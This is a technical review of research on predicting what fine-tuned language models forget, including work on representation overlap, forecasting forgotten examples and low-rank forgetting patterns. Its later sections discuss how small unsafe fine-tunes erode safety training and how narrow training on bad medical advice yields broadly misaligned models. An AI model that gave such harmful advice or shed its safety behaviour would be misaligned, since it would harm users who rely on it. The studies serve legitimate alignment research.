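Some measures track how much a model forgets but not what it forgets. KL divergence on the new task's inputs was one such measure in the digit experiments. Unlearning researchers have used distance from θ0 and FRAG to predict how much knowledge returns.

Another candidate is sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights change slightly. *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compares a Llama-2-7B model trained on Alpaca with two copies trained further on other datasets. The average of three sharpness measures was 74.6 for the first model and 76.1 and 78.5 for the copies. As sharpness rose, scores on the MMLU exam fell from 40.5 per cent to 33.5 and 23.3. Three models are too few to establish much, and the researchers measured sharpness after training, when they could already measure forgetting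 directly.

They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which moves the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. The average score on general tests was 51.9 per cent before training on one of the two datasets. Afterwards it was 52.2 per cent with SAM and 45.2 per cent without. But each SAM step needs two gradients, so they gave SAM one pass over the data and ordinary training two, to equalise the computation. The smaller number of updates may explain part of SAM's benefit.

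### Overlap between new and old facts

Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with invented places comes closer to predicting what a model forgets. They named some places by recombining pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and gave others random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Every training question asked which country a place was in, and every answer was a real country. They then tested the model on real places it had known before this training.

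The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million name-like places, accuracy on the old facts fell 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it fell 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million.

This result counts against two other explanations, that fine-tuning mainly taught the model to guess whenever it was unsure and that the model ran out of room to store facts. In either case, both kinds of name should have done similar damage. The choice of answers also hardly mattered. At a million facts, name-like places lowered performance by 38 to 41 points and random identifiers by about 4, whether the countries used as answers were real, invented or random strings.

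Kaplan and colleagues next made the names less realistic by replacing one or two of their tokens with pieces of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind:

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Drop on old facts (points) |
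|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The similarity is the average cosine at the model's last layer, and the order was the same at every layer except the earliest ones.

### The associative-memory model

To explain the pattern, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's store of facts as a single matrix. Each subject x, such as Milan, has a key k_x, which is the model's internal representation of it. Each possible answer y has a vector u_y. The memory adds up one product for every stored fact, and the score of answer y for subject x is

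s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x, with W = Σₓ u_answer(x) k_xᵀ

The model gives the answer with the highest score. One gradient step on a new fact with key k_new and answer a changes the memory by

ΔW = η (u_a − ū) k_newᵀ

where ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The scores for an old fact then change by

η · u_yᵀ(u_a − ū) · (k_newᵀ k_old)

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Suppose learning "Bergadena is in Greece" gives Greece a push of 0.1. If Bergadena's key overlaps with Milan's by 0.7, Greece's score for Milan rises by 0.07. If the keys don't overlap, Milan's scores don't change. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy when another country's score for Milan overtakes Italy's.

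Over many new facts, the relevant total is S, the sum of the squared overlaps with the old key. The chance of forgetting falls as

m / (η √(S/d))

rises, where m is the lead of the correct answer before fine-tuning and d is the number of dimensions. The model's initial confidence is thus already part of the formula, as m.

A uniform weight penalty does not account for which old facts are at risk. In these equations, an L2 penalty depends only on the size of the update, η‖u_a − ū‖‖k_new‖, which does not involve the old key. A full Fisher matrix computed on the old facts would capture the overlap between the old and new keys, but EWC's diagonal version omits the cross terms between weights.

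The model of memory predicts less well when we put the measured similarities into it. An average similarity of 0.45 means an average square of at least 0.20, so a million random identifiers should give a typical city an S of at least 200,000. Ten thousand name-like places can't give an S above 10,000, because no squared cosine exceeds 1. The random identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but the loss was at most 4 points with them and 10 with the names. Perhaps much of the raw similarity comes from something common to all the language model's representations, which doesn't help it tell one place from another. Until someone isolates the part that does help, we can use the similarities to rank kinds of data at a fixed dataset size, but not to compare datasets of different sizes.

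Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the theory predicts such rankings. Their derivation assumes that no two new facts share an answer, which cannot hold when a million places share a list of countries. It also assumes that the keys stay fixed, but the representations of old places drifted by about 11 per cent when the model learned name-like places.

The experiment compares averages over groups of facts, so it does not test whether anyone could predict which individual facts the model will lose. To test that, researchers could calculate m and S for every old fact before training, then check whether m and S together predict the losses more accurately than m alone.

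### Forecasting individual examples

In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) forecast which individual examples a model would forget. They took models that could already do many language tasks and corrected one wrong answer at a time. Each correction took 30 training steps with LoRA or full fine-tuning. They then tested the models on 100 examples from each of 36 earlier tasks to see which questions they no longer answered correctly. A model usually forgot between 1 and 10 per cent of the answers it had previously got right.

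The losses can look arbitrary. Correcting Google's FLAN-T5 model on a question about research methods made it wrongly decide that two questions about losing weight were not duplicates. The correction had lowered the logits for "not" and "duplicates" by 3.38 and 3.78. This was harmless in the research question, where neither word was a likely answer. But about a tenth of each change carried over to the weight-loss questions, where the logit for "duplicates" had been only 0.07 higher, and "not" overtook it.

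A forecast based directly on this transfer of logits worked fairly well when Jin and Ren trained only the model's final layer, with F1 scores of 70 and 68 out of 100 on two of the models. Under full fine-tuning, the scores fell to 43 and 13. They had more success with a forecaster that learns from past corrections. It turns the new and old examples into vectors h_new and h_old, and estimates the chance of forgetting as

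σ(h_oldᵀ h_new + b_old)

where σ is the logistic function and b_old reflects how often earlier corrections made the model lose the old example. Forecasting requires only the text of the two examples, so it can happen before the correction. The baseline used past frequency alone:

| Model and training | F1, past frequency | F1, with learned similarity |
|---|---|---|
| BART0 (400 million parameters), full fine-tuning | 55.8 | 67.2 |
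| FLAN-T5 (780 million), full fine-tuning | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| FLAN-T5 (780 million), LoRA | 43.9 | 48.7 |
| FLAN-T5 (3 billion), LoRA | 41.4 | 43.0 |

The gains are mostly small, and they depend on training the forecaster on similar corrections. When BART0's new errors came from tasks outside the forecaster's training data, the forecaster scored about 50, compared with 46 for predicting from how often each example had been forgotten before. Without the frequency term it scored only 35, so most of its performance on unfamiliar tasks came from information about which examples are generally easy to forget.

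Even imperfect forecasts were useful for replay. After a series of corrections, BART0 had lost 9.3 per cent of its old correct answers without replay and 5.8 per cent with random replay. Replaying the examples most at risk reduced the loss to 4.6 per cent when Jin and Ren chose them by how often they had been forgotten before, and to 1.6 per cent when they used the forecaster. Replaying the examples that the model would have forgotten reduced the loss to 0.9 per cent.

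These experiments nearly meet the standard for a useful forecast, but a single correction changes a model much less than an ordinary fine-tune does. Their main baseline was past frequency rather than the model's initial confidence, which might be hard to beat because an old answer that leads by 0.07 is an obvious candidate for forgetting.

### A simple pattern across whole datasets

In a second paper, the same researchers moved from single corrections to whole fine-tuning datasets. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned the open models OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B on 85 tasks, one at a time. After each run they measured the rise in loss on up to about 140,000 pretraining documents. This gives a table with a row for each task i and a column for each document j, which they approximated by

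z_ij ≈ α₁ᵢβ₁ⱼ + α₂ᵢβ₂ⱼ + … + α_rᵢβ_rⱼ

With r = 1, each task has one overall strength and each document one overall fragility, so every task damages the documents in the same order. The fit with r = 1 accounted for more than half of the variation in forgetting, and the fit with r = 3 for at least 69 per cent. We would expect a large share at r = 1 if most of the damage came from one common shift, like the one in the experiments with invented biographies.

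On a smaller set of 19 tasks, three components accounted for over 88 per cent of the variation in the older Pythia and MPT models but only about 65 per cent in the newer OLMo 2. Forgetting may therefore be harder to predict in more capable models. These percentages measure how well the formula matches the data it was fitted to. With only 19 tasks, the three components have about one adjustable number for every six table entries, which makes a good fit easier.

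A fairer test uses tasks that were not used to fit the formula. Jin and Ren fine-tuned the model on a new task, measured the damage to 30 randomly chosen examples, and used the factorised pattern to predict the damage to the rest. Their baseline added an average effect for the task to an average effect for the document. Compared with this baseline, the factorised pattern reduced the typical error on tasks similar to the earlier ones by 22 per cent for MPT, but by only 3.5 per cent for OLMo-7B and hardly at all for OLMo-1B. On less similar tasks, it reduced the error by 30 per cent for MPT and increased it by 4 per cent for an instruction-tuned OLMo-7B. For examples where the instruction-tuned model's answers were scored as right or wrong, the F1 score on similar tasks was 58.2, compared with 55.8 for the baseline and 6.4 for random guessing.

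This method needs results from a model already trained on the new task. In a version that takes less compute, Jin and Ren measured the 30 examples after the first tenth of the training steps and used the forecasts to choose replay examples for the remaining steps. Replaying these examples worked better than replaying random ones in three of their setups. Developers can use this version to guide a run in progress, but not to decide whether to start one.

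A forecaster based on the text of the two examples, adapted from their first paper, did no better than the additive baseline in most of these tests. Simple measures of similarity did worse still. On OLMo-1B, forgetting had a correlation of 0.02 with the similarity of the model's representations and 0.06 with the similarity of the gradients. Multiplying each document's gradient by the actual change in the weights gives a first-order estimate of how much its loss should change, but this estimate had a correlation of −0.003 with forgetting. The quadratic model starts from the same local approximation, which suggests that it would also be poor at predicting how much single documents are forgotten, even when the final weights are known.

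The 0.02 is hard to reconcile with the orderly results for invented places. Kaplan and colleagues varied the overlap deliberately and kept the question, the relation and the number of facts the same. Jin and Ren compared whole tasks with whole documents, which differ in many ways besides overlap. A document may also share a few important features with the new data even if the two look different overall.

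### Forgetting as a mistaken guess about the task

A model may fail to use knowledge it still has because it misjudges what a prompt is asking for. Jin and Ren cite work by Kotha and others that interprets catastrophic forgetting as a matter of implicit inference. In Bayesian terms, we can write the model's prediction as

p(answer | prompt) = Σₜ p(t | prompt) · p(answer | prompt, t)

where t is the task that the prompt might represent. Fine-tuning may leave the ability to do each task, p(answer | prompt, t), intact but make the new task seem more likely whatever the prompt.

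If fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the new task by 100, a prompt that favoured the old task by 9 to 1 will favour the new one by 100 to 9, and the probability of the old task will fall from 90 to 8 per cent. After the same change, a prompt that favoured the old task by 9,999 to 1 will still give it a probability of 99 per cent. Rewording a question so that it looks less like the fine-tuning data should therefore restore the answer without further training.

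Some of Kaplan and colleagues' results fit this account. Training only on well-known facts lowered accuracy on the most weakly held ones, even though no new facts were there to interfere. The researchers suggest that the training reinforced a way of retrieving well-known facts that made weakly held ones harder to retrieve, and they accept that some of the forgetting elsewhere in their experiments may be failed recall. The account also fits the finding that broad misbehaviour returns when prompts contain cues from the training data.

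But this can't be the whole explanation, because the representations of French also eventually degraded in the bilingual model that was then trained only on English, and rewording a prompt cannot recover information that the weights no longer hold. The account is also about prompts more than individual facts, since the model could still recall a fact in one wording but not in another. A good test would be to prompt the model for each fact in several wordings before and after fine-tuning, and check whether the odds of each task, estimated beforehand, predict which wordings fail.

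### The amount of data behind a behaviour

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model keeps whatever it learned from the most data. Pretraining uses far more text than safety training, so later fine-tuning should weaken the effects of safety training first.

Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A text with probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, so a lower loss means better compression. They represent each dataset as a tree in which every path is a possible text, and assume that a model of limited size can learn the tree only to a limited depth. For a large dataset D1, a small dataset D2 and a little new data D3, they derive that

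rate of change on D2 ≈ k × rate of change on D1, where k = |D1| / |D2|

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer one stretches less under the same force. If pretraining used two trillion tokens and safety training used 20 million, then k, the ratio of the two, is 100,000.

The derivation describes fine-tuning only loosely. It assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, as exact Bayesian updating would in effect do. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves out D1, so the loss does not depend on D1's size, and any protection has to come from the shape of the loss around θ0.

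The factor k also depends on details of the assumptions. Suppose the datasets have no text in common and a compressor gives each text a probability equal to its share of the combined data. Adding D3 then reduces the share of every text in D1 and D2 by the same proportion, so the loss rises equally on both. Ji and colleagues get their result by assuming that the probabilities within each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare. They describe this assumption as the theory's main limitation.

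Their experiments test the direction of the effect but not the ratio. In the first, they saved a model at three points during fine-tuning and collected answers from each version. They then trained backwards (later versions on earlier versions' answers) and forwards (the reverse). Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some differences were large, such as 0.167 against 0.235, but one was only 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also use different target texts, and one version's answers may be easier to predict than another's. Subtracting each version's loss on its own answers would remove this problem.

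The second experiment is more persuasive. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training were safer at first, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than the others. The same pattern appeared when positive and negative film reviews replaced the safe and unsafe answers. The initial decline was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. However, more safe training may give a model a clearer internal distinction between safe and unsafe answers, which a few unsafe examples can then reverse. That explanation doesn't depend on the size of the pretraining corpus.

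Two results from other experiments show that the content of new data can matter more than its volume. Training on a million facts about name-like places did about ten times as much damage as training on a million facts about random identifiers. Llama-2-7B-Chat kept its refusals after training on ORCA but lost some of them after training on the smaller Dolly dataset.

### Why broad misbehaviour is easier to learn

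Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, investigated why narrow training, for example on bad medical advice, leads to broad misbehaviour. They found that a model can learn only the narrow behaviour, but that the general solution is "measurably more stable and more efficient". They also cite a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict the broad misbehaviour.

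A small calculation shows how a preference for small changes in the weights could produce this result. Suppose every prompt activates a common feature with strength 1, and medical prompts also activate a medical feature with strength 0.5. Training adjusts two weights, w₁ and w₂, until the shift toward bad advice on medical prompts is

w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1

| Solution | w₁ | w₂ | Squared size | Shift on other prompts |
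|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Narrow | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Both solutions fit the medical data perfectly, but the L2 penalty is five times as large for the narrow one. L2-SP and gradient descent from the pretrained weights would therefore both favour the broad solution. In this example, staying close to θ0 makes it harder to preserve the model's other behaviour. Penalising changes to the model's answers to non-medical prompts would instead push w₁ toward zero.

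*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update on the same work, describes how the researchers obtained the narrow solution by training models with a KL penalty that preserves their behaviour in other domains. These models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. The method worked with rank-1 and rank-32 LoRA and with steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to a model's activations. Kaczér and colleagues, by contrast, applied their KL penalty to the harmful training data itself, so it weakened the narrow behaviour too.

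A reader's comment under *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* offers the related explanation that a change of personality applies to every input, whereas a conditional rule requires the model to learn when to apply it. Either explanation would account for why the narrow solution is harder to learn, but both were proposed after the result was known. A stronger test would use how hard each solution is to learn to predict how far the effects of a new dataset will spread.

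Later work gives partial support. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules and found no strong run that matched the training loss and kept better general behaviour. They also found that they could predict how misaligned the model's answers to test questions would be after the narrow fine-tune from its activations on those questions beforehand. This is close to an item-by-item forecast, but the predictor has to learn from the scores of a model that has already gone through the fine-tune. It would also need to beat a simple list of questions that usually attract bad answers.

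*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how stable the phenomenon is. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost at once. With those differences removed, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper also finds only limited evidence for a stable internal sign of misalignment, whereas Soligo and colleagues report isolating a concrete representation of it. If something as superficial as length can change the result, forecasts based on the meaning of the training data will sometimes fail.

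### How the accounts compare

Most of these accounts predict an average, an ordering or a type of behaviour. Only the forecasts for single corrections both identified individual items in advance and beat a simple baseline on new cases.

| Account | Quantity predicted | Tested out of sample? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of the loss | Total forgetting | No; measured after training | Same order as forgetting in three models |
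| Overlap of representations | Which kinds of new fact do most damage | Overlap measured beforehand, but no forecast for individual facts | Correct order at 10,000 facts; measured overlaps fail across dataset sizes |
| Past forgetting and learned similarity | Which examples one correction will make the model lose | Yes, on new corrections | F1 about 2 to 11 points above past frequency; about 4 on unfamiliar tasks |
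| Low-rank pattern | Rise in loss on each old example | Yes, on new tasks, but needs 30 results during or after training | Large gains for MPT; small or none for most OLMo models |
| Implicit inference | Which prompts still bring out an ability | No forecast of individual items | Fits the loss of weakly held facts, but not degraded representations |
| Data volume | How fast safety training fades relative to pretraining | Direction only; ratio not tested | Direction fits, but the content of the new data can matter more |
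| Preference for small changes | Whether a narrow task changes behaviour broadly | No; proposed after the discovery | Narrow solution reached with a KL penalty on other domains |
| Activations before fine-tuning | Misalignment on each test question | Activations recorded beforehand; predictor needs later scores | Predictive, but not shown to beat a simple baseline |
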